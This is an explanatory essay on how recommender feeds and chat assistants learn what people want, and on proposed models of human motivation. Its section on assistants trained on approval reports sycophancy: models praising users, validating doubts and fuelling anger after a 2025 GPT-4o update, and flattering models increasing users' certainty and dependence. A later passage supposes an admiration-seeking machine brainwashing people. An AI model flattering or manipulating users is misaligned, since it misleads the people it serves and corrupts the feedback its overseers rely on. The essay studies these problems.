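Social media feeds and chat assistants already learn from the behaviour of billions of people what to offer them. Most of these systems assume little about motivation except that people want what they click on, watch or approve of. Together they amount to a large trial of learning values without a model of motivation. The trial is badly controlled, because the companies that run it also want people's time and money.

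A recommendation feed ranks posts or videos mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A feed that learned from the old woman's glances would fill with alarming headlines. It is harder to establish how often this happens to real people, and why.

### Two selves and one stream of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They leave out the pursuit of profit, which critics of social media usually blame. The platform is like a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes that the host will take the bowl away.

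In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability p that the video has hooked the impulsive self, in which case the user watches another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video while it is still interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability q. Watching a video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. On average, then,

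videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos the user wants to watch, and p/(1 − p) is the number she watches after she has had enough. The reflective self foresees this and stays away if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose the old woman watches gardening videos on her tablet, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| What the platform offers | p | q | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
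|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original videos | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that hold her interest longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |
| Catchier videos | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Very catchy videos | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even catchier videos | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The user watches 19 videos whether the platform makes them more interesting or much catchier, but her benefit is 19 in the first case and 1 in the second. The platform cannot tell from her viewing time which it has done. If it keeps making the videos catchier, her viewing rises to about 20 videos and then stops abruptly when she quits the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only catchiness changes, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

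Catchiness can also benefit her. If catchier videos are better, so that v = 2 + p, her benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p = 0.7. In that case, a platform that tried to eliminate every video she regretted watching would leave her worse off.

The platform could learn more by asking her how many videos she wants to watch. If she says 10 but watches 19, the formula gives p = 0.9. Some behaviour would help too, since the videos are probably too catchy if many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, or if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app. *Recommended Selves* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are preferences about which of one's own desires to act on, so a recommender designed to respect them could hardly avoid asking. This is closer to Kleinberg and colleagues' position than it looks, because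 they can interpret a break or a long session only by first assuming that people have two selves and that the reflective one is right about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others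 like it.

The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied. A positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher than the most recent posts.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see posts like it, political posts | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
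| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. So the feed that kept people on the platform longer also selected political posts that they said they wanted less. This is the best evidence here that a feed learned salience instead of significance, although wanting to see more of something is only a rough sign that it matters. Across all posts, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so their engagement carried some information about what they wanted.

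Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts, keeping the ten that the person most wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore show people more of what they already believe. There may also have been few civil posts from opponents to keep, since there were only about twenty posts to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without this side effect, but that rule was based on the researchers' values rather than the readers'.

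### Asking people a better question

Several recent field experiments have tried to improve feeds by asking people what they want. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube's short videos. Users tell it what they want more or less of, and it keeps prompting them as they watch. For example, if someone dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, the extension asks whether to avoid such clips in future. It simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and also adds or removes videos itself.

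Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used a simpler version that let them state preferences but required them to take the initiative. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% with the simpler one. Users of the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. The study was very small, and the full system also steered the feed automatically, which Barua and colleagues consider the main reason for its better feeds. The result therefore does not show how much the extra questions contributed on their own.

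An interview can also help people say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from an interview, compared with 50% in the baseline feed, and disapproved of 22%, compared with 28%. The interview also seems to have made them harder to please. Compared with interviewed participants, people who had set up their feeds by hand had about 1.36 times the odds of giving the same baseline posts a higher rating. This is a modest parallel to Charles Taylor's claim that stating one's values can change them.

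What people are asked to choose may also matter. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large experiment on Facebook with an interface that prompted people to choose their news actively. The interface brought their news sources closer to their stated preferences and made those sources less partisan. Milli and colleagues, however, had found that ranking by stated preference mostly removed posts from the other side. Perhaps people want more balance when they consider their news as a whole than when they judge one post at a time.

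The largest test comes from Meta, which had been guessing users' interests from their behaviour and found that only 48.3% of the matches it identified were real. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company began asking randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests, and trained a small model to predict the answers. The share of correct matches rose to 63.2%. In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, and the survey measures interest, which is narrower than what people care about.

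The new model took Meta's existing predictions of behaviour as inputs, so the clicks already contained information about people's interests. Meta used the survey answers to learn how to interpret that information. This supports the view that designers can improve a system by asking people a well-chosen question, without a theory of why anything matters to them.

However, a company may choose which question to ask users based on its own interests. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would come back the next day. Neither asking whether a video was worth the user's time nor asking whether it matched their interests significantly improved the predictions. Asking how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, so the researchers built that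 question into the ranking. In a 14-day trial, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

Fewer complaints suggest that users benefited somewhat. But someone who cannot stop scrolling could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time seems to come closer to what users think on reflection, but it was less useful for predicting what the company wanted to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a benevolent platform could mistake compulsion for enjoyment. Studies of commercial platforms cannot show how much of the harm comes from that mistake and how much from the companies' aims.

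Designers can also rank posts by their own idea of what is good for people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted content such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not measurably change. No model of an individual's motivation would settle whether the reduction in hostility should count for more than the worse experience.

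### Assistants trained on approval

Developers of chat assistants do ask people for their opinion, usually by having them compare two answers or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This avoids some problems with clicks but rewards assistants for telling people what they like to hear. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) recall in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that experiments in the 1990s found that people prefer computers that flatter them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters in the comparisons used to train assistants were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

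Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a constant habit in the model. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. The agreeable answer's reward is then only ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2 higher under the formula used in RLHF, but a policy that maximised reward would give that answer every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

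On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they said. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, reports that the model had also begun to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

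An extra signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while thumbs-up/down ratings give them 0 and 2. If the ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 2 to 1.5. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 3 to 2.

OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and had no specific test for flattery at that stage. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The testers had noticed something that the ratings did not show, though they had no written theory of motivation either. Their unease is evidence that people's implicit models of motivation can be useful, and that a company can overrule them when its measurements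 look favourable.

Flattery extended beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the model was helping.

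### Systems that change what people want

These participants' attitudes changed during the conversation. Kirk and colleagues reject three common assumptions in alignment research, namely that human preferences are stable, defined in advance and independent of the system. They expect the problem to grow as assistants remember more about their users and come to seem like companions. They acknowledge that most studies of how people respond to computers last a single session and so reveal little about a relationship lasting months.

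Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the influence may depend on the platform or on whether the algorithm is turned on or off.

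A recommender can also preserve a change that somebody else began. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a good cause. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Someone who looked only at the later data might have mistaken the campaign's effects for people's settled tastes.

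Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that researchers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target. They describe preferences as having layers, which include passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and, at the most abstract, values. All of these can change, and people form them partly by acting, using tools and answering questions. In their framework, each action a system takes may alter both the world and the person who evaluates it, so designers have to control the system's influence on how people's preferences develop.

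Suppose a man shows his poems to an assistant. At first he would rate honest criticism 7 out of 10 and flattery 6, but after months of flattery he would rate criticism 3 and flattery 9. A system trained to maximise his later ratings would learn to flatter him, because a 9 is better than the 7 he would have given honesty. By his original standard, the flattery is still worth 6. An error model can't be used to identify the mistaken ratings until someone decides which standard to measure error against.

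Keeping the original standard is not always right. Another man might begin by rating criticism 4, learn from it how to write, and end by rating it 9. He too has come to prefer what the assistant gave him, but most people would call this education. Kanwal and Tran propose that changes in a person's values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information and free of manipulation, and should leave the person more capable. The second man's change seems to meet these conditions, but the first man's does not if he now believes his poems are better than they are. To apply the conditions, a designer has to know whether a man's ratings rose because he learned about poetry or because he came to depend on praise, and the ratings do not record the reason.

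## Proposed models of human motivation

A source model might help a designer learn why the poet's ratings changed. Researchers have proposed source models that start from feelings, brain structure, how one value depends on another, and the reasons people give for their choices. Most of these proposals are still only arguments.

### Values as concepts charged with feeling

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that economists study preferences by recording what people choose and ignoring why. In one psychology task, a child sees a tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the tray she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from the results would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

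A black box also gives no guidance when the world changes. American landowners traditionally owned the air above their land without limit, which became a problem when aeroplanes began to cross it. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little that they cared about and everyone gained air travel. A machine that had learned only the old preference, without the reasons for it, could not have reached that conclusion.

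Sotala's alternative draws on reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward, what an agent gets now, from the value of a state, the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. To learn efficiently, an agent has to treat states of similar value alike. When DeepMind's Atari program played Space Invaders, its internal representation placed positions of similar value close together, even when they looked different on the screen. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in this way, and that the brain records their worth at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with an idea. Affect depends on the state of the body, as a record of value should. For example, rats normally dislike very salty food, but rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition.

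On this account, a value can outlast whatever first made it rewarding. The old woman may have grown fond of her chipped cup over breakfasts with her husband, and the cup can keep its feeling now that the breakfasts have ended. Other values are only instrumental and lose their appeal once they stop leading to anything. A machine has to know which kind it is dealing with. Sotala outlines how it might learn a person's values:

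1. It finds out what that person finds rewarding, including food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions.
2. It maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to each.
3. It uses the map to rank outcomes.
4. If an outcome is unfamiliar, it estimates how rewarding the person would find living with it, and how they would then come to value it.

The second step looks the hardest, because a machine would have to infer feelings from words, faces and behaviour, all of which need interpreting. The evidence Sotala cites concerns parts of the theory. In one survey, the feelings that high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it. In a toy simulation, an agent with simple emotions learned faster than one without, because its emotions gave it feedback on its progress before it reached its goal. Sotala says that the theory is not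 yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher aims, as the chocolate eater does.

### Drives shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, want to give machines better starting assumptions. They imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. To prevent such mistakes, they divide human values into three parts: values people share with other mammals, human thought, and thousands of years of culture. For the first part, they use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems are located mostly in the older regions of the mammalian brain. The panic system, for example, distresses a young animal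 when it loses its mother, which drives it towards others.

Sarma and Hay propose using the list as a prior for inverse reinforcement learning, so that the machine needs fewer observations. Suppose the kitchen robot picks up the chipped cup and the old woman gasps. If a gasp is 20 times more likely when she is attached to the cup, a robot that had given attachment a probability of 1 in 1,000 would raise it to only 2%. A robot that expected mammals to form bonds, and so started at 1 in 10, would raise it to 69% and put the cup down.

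Sarma and Hay also hope that shared drives will make conflicts easier to settle. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit both. They suggest that some conflicts between cultures may be like this. But a shared drive can also cause a conflict, as when two mothers who both love their children want the last place at the same school. Sarma and Hay propose testing their idea by inferring reward functions from videos of people and other mammals and comparing those functions, though they thought the technology was not yet ready.

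### Steering up a gradient

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, look much further back in evolution, to taxis, which is movement towards or away from something, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar. They propose that valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state, began as a link between an animal's bodily condition and its steering, and that later animals used the same mechanism to steer through a range of internal bodily states.

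In their model, an animal's reward depends on which way it is moving. They take the logarithm of the density of an attractant, such as the smell of food, and measure how quickly it rises in the direction of travel:

reward = steepness of the log density × speed × cos θ

θ is the angle between the animal's path and the direction in which density rises fastest. Suppose the density doubles every centimetre and a worm crawls one centimetre a minute. The steepness is then ln 2, or about 0.69. The worm's reward per minute is 0.69 if it heads straight for the food, 0.35 if it veers off by 60 degrees, 0 if it crawls sideways and −0.69 if it turns back. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 1 to 2 gives the same reward as a rise from 100 to 200. Some sensory neurons in worms appear to signal such relative changes.

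The body sets a weight for each attractant. Sennesh and Ramstead call this weight salience, although it reflects what the animal needs more than what catches its attention. Suppose the weighted slopes add up, and a worm crawling towards food gains 0.7 from the smell and loses 0.9 because the ground is getting too hot. If hunger gives food a weight of 2, the reward is 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, and the worm keeps going. Once it has eaten and the weight falls to 0.5, the reward for the same movement is −0.55, so it turns round. Like homeostatic reward, this weighting makes the value of food depend on the state of the body, but it also applies at every moment of the search.

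Sennesh and Ramstead chose to study the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* mainly because it hardly learns to associate events over time. It responds to what it senses now, so an observer doesn't have to work out what it believes, as they would with a mouse that runs towards a lever because it expects food later. Researchers have also mapped all the connections in the worm's nervous system and know a good deal about how its internal sensors influence its external ones, and its steering follows fixed patterns that are easy to measure.

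The model could ease the identifiability problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies when the planner is unknown, but biologists can supply the worm's planner, which is to climb the gradient with some random wandering. In such a random walk, an undisturbed worm would eventually divide its time between places in proportion to the density. If it spent three times as long in one spot as in another of the same size, the log density there would be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Sennesh and Ramstead claim only that a model of affect "may provide an inductive bias" that helps with people too.

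People are harder to model than the worm because they act on expectations, so an observer would need to know what they believe as well as what they feel. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that a human version would have to add learning over time, concepts and an understanding of other minds. They have not yet built the worm model, and the experiments they cite support only some of its parts.

The biology is also unsettled. Sarma and Hay rely on seven distinct emotional systems, while Sennesh and Ramstead draw on researchers who describe feeling mainly along two dimensions, valence and arousal. A robot using the first theory would try to determine whether the old woman was frightened or grieving, while a robot using only the second would register that she was upset and how strongly. The robot might respond to grief by keeping her company and to fear by removing a threat, so the choice of theory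 could change what it does.

### Whether feeling good is what people value

Even if one of these theories is right about feelings, feelings may be the wrong thing for a machine to learn. If seeing the chipped cup saddens the old woman, a robot that read her face and tried to improve her mood would hide it, and she would be horrified. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may enjoy none of it and still think that nothing he did that week mattered more. The formula for the worm gives no reward to someone who already has what she wants and stays where she is.

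It is unclear which feeling to measure. Animal experiments have shown that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and that some interventions suppress one without the other. Sotala chooses liking, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Defenders of the feeling-based approach can reply that feelings attach to ideas as well as experiences. The old woman might be happier from day to day without the cup, but the idea of losing it appals her. Sotala relies on this point to stop a machine from rewiring people's brains to make them content. The machine would judge its plans by people's present values, and most people find the idea of such rewiring repellent.

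This answers the crudest version of the objection, but feelings about ideas can also mislead. Sotala notes that a man who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about being invited to zoos, and then about any situation that might lead to an invitation. Learned values should spread in this way, from one state to the states that lead to it. Yet a robot that kept his friends away would be serving his phobia, which he would probably rather lose. He may also feel bad about being so fearful, and the robot couldn't determine from these two conflicting feelings alone which should take priority.

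Sotala suggests that the machine could predict which side of the conflict would come to feel right to the person after they had thought about both. But he expects the result to depend on which dilemma the person considers first. A machine might also nudge someone towards whichever set of values is easiest to satisfy, if their current values permit it. This is dangerous because someone like the flattered poet might happily agree to be nudged towards a taste for praise.

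### Innate drives and a learned picture of the world

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) tries to explain how evolution could make people care about one another. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a picture of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and supplies the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the related suggestion that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain.

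The difficulty is that the two parts share no language. The cortex learns what it means that a friend is in trouble, but it stores this in patterns of activity that carry no labels. The steering subsystem has no idea which pattern stands for a friend in trouble, so it cannot simply attach a reward to it. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the problem in four steps. Suppose a woman called Anna notices her colleague Zoe:

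1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking signal that another person is present.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws Anna's attention away from her own bodily sensations.
3. Her cortex is now occupied with Zoe, so any patterns for feelings that become active reflect how Zoe seems to feel.
4. A predictor that has learned from Anna's own life what those patterns mean reports a feeling, such as distress, to the steering subsystem.

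The steering subsystem then rewards or punishes Anna according to how she regards Zoe. As a rough formula,

Anna's reward = how much is at stake × how friendly she feels towards Zoe × how good Zoe seems to feel

The friendliness term is negative for enemies. If Zoe is a friend and looks unhappy, Anna feels bad, and she feels worse if Zoe is also her boss, since more is at stake. If Zoe is an enemy, two negatives multiply to give a positive, and Anna enjoys Zoe's misery. Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about Anna. She therefore learns to seek the good feelings that other people have about her in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he separates four kinds of reward:

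| | Zoe's feelings in general | Zoe's feelings about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend | Sympathy: Anna wants her to be happy | Approval: Anna wants to be liked and admired |
| Zoe is an enemy | Schadenfreude: Anna wants her to suffer | Provocation: Anna wants to pick a fight |

A machine with this model could ask better questions about behaviour. Two people may give the same amount to a hospital, one out of sympathy and the other for approval, and only the first is likely to keep giving if the hospital stops printing donors' names. The model might also help with the poet. Criticism from someone he admires and flattery from a machine he treats as a friend could both bring him approval, so the robot would also have to check whether his judgement of other people's poems had improved.

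Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is more interested in giving such drives to a future machine that learns as a brain does. He would include sympathy and approval and leave out the other two. He thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous, because a powerful machine might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them, which is the most extreme form of the objection about valence. He hopes approval would counteract this by making the machine proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. But a machine that craved admiration might brainwash people into giving it, and a machine whose detectors triggered too easily might spend its efforts on the welfare of teddy bears. He considers the right balance between the drives an open question. He also notes that nobody has a comprehensive model of human emotions, which would help with every method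 he considers for building in these drives.

The circuit is a hypothesis. Rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly towards them, which fits the model. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He is sure of the division into two subsystems but much less sure of the particular circuits. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for experimental data, especially maps of the brain's connections, to test the ideas he has reached by theorizing.

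Readers have raised possible counterexamples. One, commenting on *Social drives 1*, cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of people said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. If people simply found their enemies' suffering pleasant, we would expect most to say no. People may overstate their mercy in surveys. They may also act from religious duty, but then the model would need to include duty. Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 2* (2025), points out that people punish harmless breaches of custom, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. A wish for approval could keep such a custom going but does not explain how it began. One reply suggests that it may begin for reasons unrelated to social drives.

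Beren Millidge gives culture a much larger role in *The computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum. He argues that values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that innate rewards influence behaviour more than they influence values. He warns that much of this goes well beyond established science. On his account, innate rewards would explain why the man eats chocolate every evening, and what the man has heard and read about health would explain why he thinks he shouldn't. A language model could then learn the man's values from text without a theory of his drives, but it would need to know about his drives to predict what he will do tonight.

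### Why a cause is not a justification

In Byrnes's theory, sympathy and schadenfreude come from the same circuit and are equally natural. His decision to give a machine sympathy but not schadenfreude must therefore rest on something besides neuroscience. Most people would agree with the decision on moral grounds.

Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker made this objection to value alignment generally in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They warn against the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean drawing conclusions about what is right from facts alone. In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates human values or behaviour, so it risks copying whatever is wrong with them. Anchored alignment bases the machine's values on ethical concepts that do not depend on what people happen to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider anchored alignment more promising,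 including hybrids that combine ethical principles with facts about people.

The objection also applies to a source model, even though it goes deeper than behaviour. Suppose a landlord turns away foreign tenants because he is afraid of strangers. The robot that handles his lettings could learn from a perfect source model where the fear came from and how strong it is, but not whether to reject the next applicant. Sarma and Hay face the same question about rage, which is on their list of mammalian values alongside care.

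A source model only describes the landlord's values, and describing them is not a fallacy. But the robot also has to act, so its designer must decide which of those values it will serve. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the designer needs normative assumptions even earlier, just to work out what the landlord values.

Source models are still useful despite this objection. Suppose the designer adopts the principle that a robot should not act on a fear that would disappear if its owner knew the facts. To apply this principle, the robot needs a source model that represents the landlord's fear as depending on a false belief about crime.

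### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, begins with preferences that people have never had occasion to show. He is confident that a cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin. He infers this from values that almost everyone has, such as staying healthy, rather than from anything the cousin has done with scorpions. He thinks that machines could make the same kind of inference, and that they will need it more as they become able to bring about unprecedented situations.

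Statistics can do some of this work, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. But de Font-Reaulx expects statistical methods to fail when the circumstances are highly personal or when nothing similar has happened before. His own method gives each outcome an intrinsic value and adds the difference it makes to other things the person values:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + its total impact on other valued outcomes

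One outcome's impact on another is the value the person expects from the second if the first occurs, minus the value they expect from it if the first does not occur. His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 0.3 to 0.1.

| | Chance of flu | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
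| Vaccinated | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−100) = −10 |
| Not vaccinated | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−100) = −30 |

The impact is −10 − (−30) = +20, so vaccination is worth +20 to her if she has no feelings about the injection itself. If she hates needles enough to give the injection an intrinsic value of −5, the total is +15. If that value is −25, the total is −5 and she refuses, although she dislikes flu as much as before. If she is already immune, vaccination has no impact and is worth nothing.

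Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's getting the injection that being vaccinated is itself rewarding to her. A robot that had learned this would remind her to have the injection even after flu had died out. It would also have no reason to open a window when a visitor was coughing, because it would not have learned that she was trying to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx blames the common practice of reducing values to a single utility function, which can record that she values both vaccination and good health but not that she values vaccination because she values good health.

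The probabilities in the formula have to be causal. If vaccinated people in Miriam's town also tended to live in less crowded houses, they would catch flu less often for two reasons, and comparing them with unvaccinated neighbours would exaggerate the vaccine's effect. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what Miriam believes would happen if she were vaccinated and everything that led up to that moment stayed the same.

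Inferring a woman's view of flu from the value she places on vaccination is harder than the reverse. She might value vaccination at +20 because she rates flu at −100 and expects her risk to fall by 0.2, or because she rates flu at −200 and expects a fall of 0.1. A machine needs information about her beliefs to distinguish these cases. False beliefs create a further difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. If a man smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, it is unclear whether a machine with accurate information should buy him cigarettes.

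De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, contrary to what many AI safety researchers assume. His argument shows that a machine need not learn every value separately, since a few basic values and a good understanding of causes would produce many others. But it does not show how many basic values there are, and Yudkowsky claimed that there are many and that leaving one out may be disastrous. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience that explains decisions by calculations of expected value, but he offers no experiment in which a machine learned someone's values by his method.

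The chipped cup is also a difficult case for him. If the old woman valued it because it helped her remember her husband, a good photograph would do as well, and an identical cup might too. She would accept neither, so the formula has to give this particular cup an intrinsic value. But then the formula no longer explains why she would also want to keep her husband's reading glasses. The cup matters to her because of its history, but the formula only counts what a thing will lead to.

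### What people attend to when they choose well

A robot could instead ask her what she looks for when she decides what to keep. She might say she looks for things her husband used every day, which would include the cup and the glasses but not a replica. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman propose such a method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They treat a value as a way of paying attention, meaning the things a person looks for when making a choice that matters to them. Their model describes what a person thinks is worth noticing, whereas the attention models in the earlier experiments describe what a person happened to notice.

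In their method, a language model interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. It keeps asking what they would attend to until it can summarise the value behind their opinion on a card. Participants then judge, for pairs of cards, whether a person who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgements link the cards into a network called a moral graph, which shows which values people consider wisest in which situations.

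Klingefjord and his colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not voted their value the wisest. Values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert. These results are encouraging for a way of reaching agreement, but they measure what people thought of the process, and a chatbot trained on the graph might still give poor advice.

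The method also depends on people knowing what moves them. Sotala describes a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, used two kinds of contraception and came to no harm. Most people condemned the pair at once, and some said that a child might have birth defects, which the story had ruled out. If a machine's predictions relied on this explanation, it would predict that reminding these people of the contraception would change their minds. Asking people what they attend to may produce fewer invented reasons than asking them to defend a judgment, but the interviewer's questions could still suggest answers.

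The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work on reasons influenced this approach, raises a different problem for any machine that ranks options. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she imagines a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, neither of which tastes better than the other. Making the tea slightly more fragrant improves it, but it may still not be better than the coffee. If the coffee and the original tea had been equally good, any improvement should have made the tea better than the coffee. Chang concludes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being on a par.

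No reward function can represent this parity between the coffee and the tea. If it gives the coffee and the first tea the same number and the better tea a higher one, it must also rank the better tea above the coffee. The exponential formula makes the difference measurable. Suppose a woman chooses the coffee and the first tea equally often but takes the better tea over the first one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the better tea is one unit ahead, so the formula predicts that she will also take it over the coffee 73% of the time. If the coffee and the better tea are on a par, she might still choose the coffee about half the time. Critics of Chang say that such a person is unsure which she likes more, or that "better" is a vague word. Chang replies that people can know the flavours perfectly well and still be in this position.

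Chang thinks many of life's hardest choices have the same structure as the choice between drinks. The old woman may have to decide whether to stay in her house or move near her daughter, with neither choice better than the other. In later work, Chang argues that people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, and that the commitment gives them a new reason. If Chang is right, the robot could study the old woman's feelings, drives and beliefs for years without finding out which home she values more, because she will not value one more until she commits to it.

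## Whether safe behaviour requires capturing human values

Some researchers think a machine can be safe without a full account of what people value, as long as it refuses certain actions, keeps to the norms of its job, or defers to people when it is unsure. For example, a robot that cannot find out which home the old woman values more can still behave well by leaving the decision to her.

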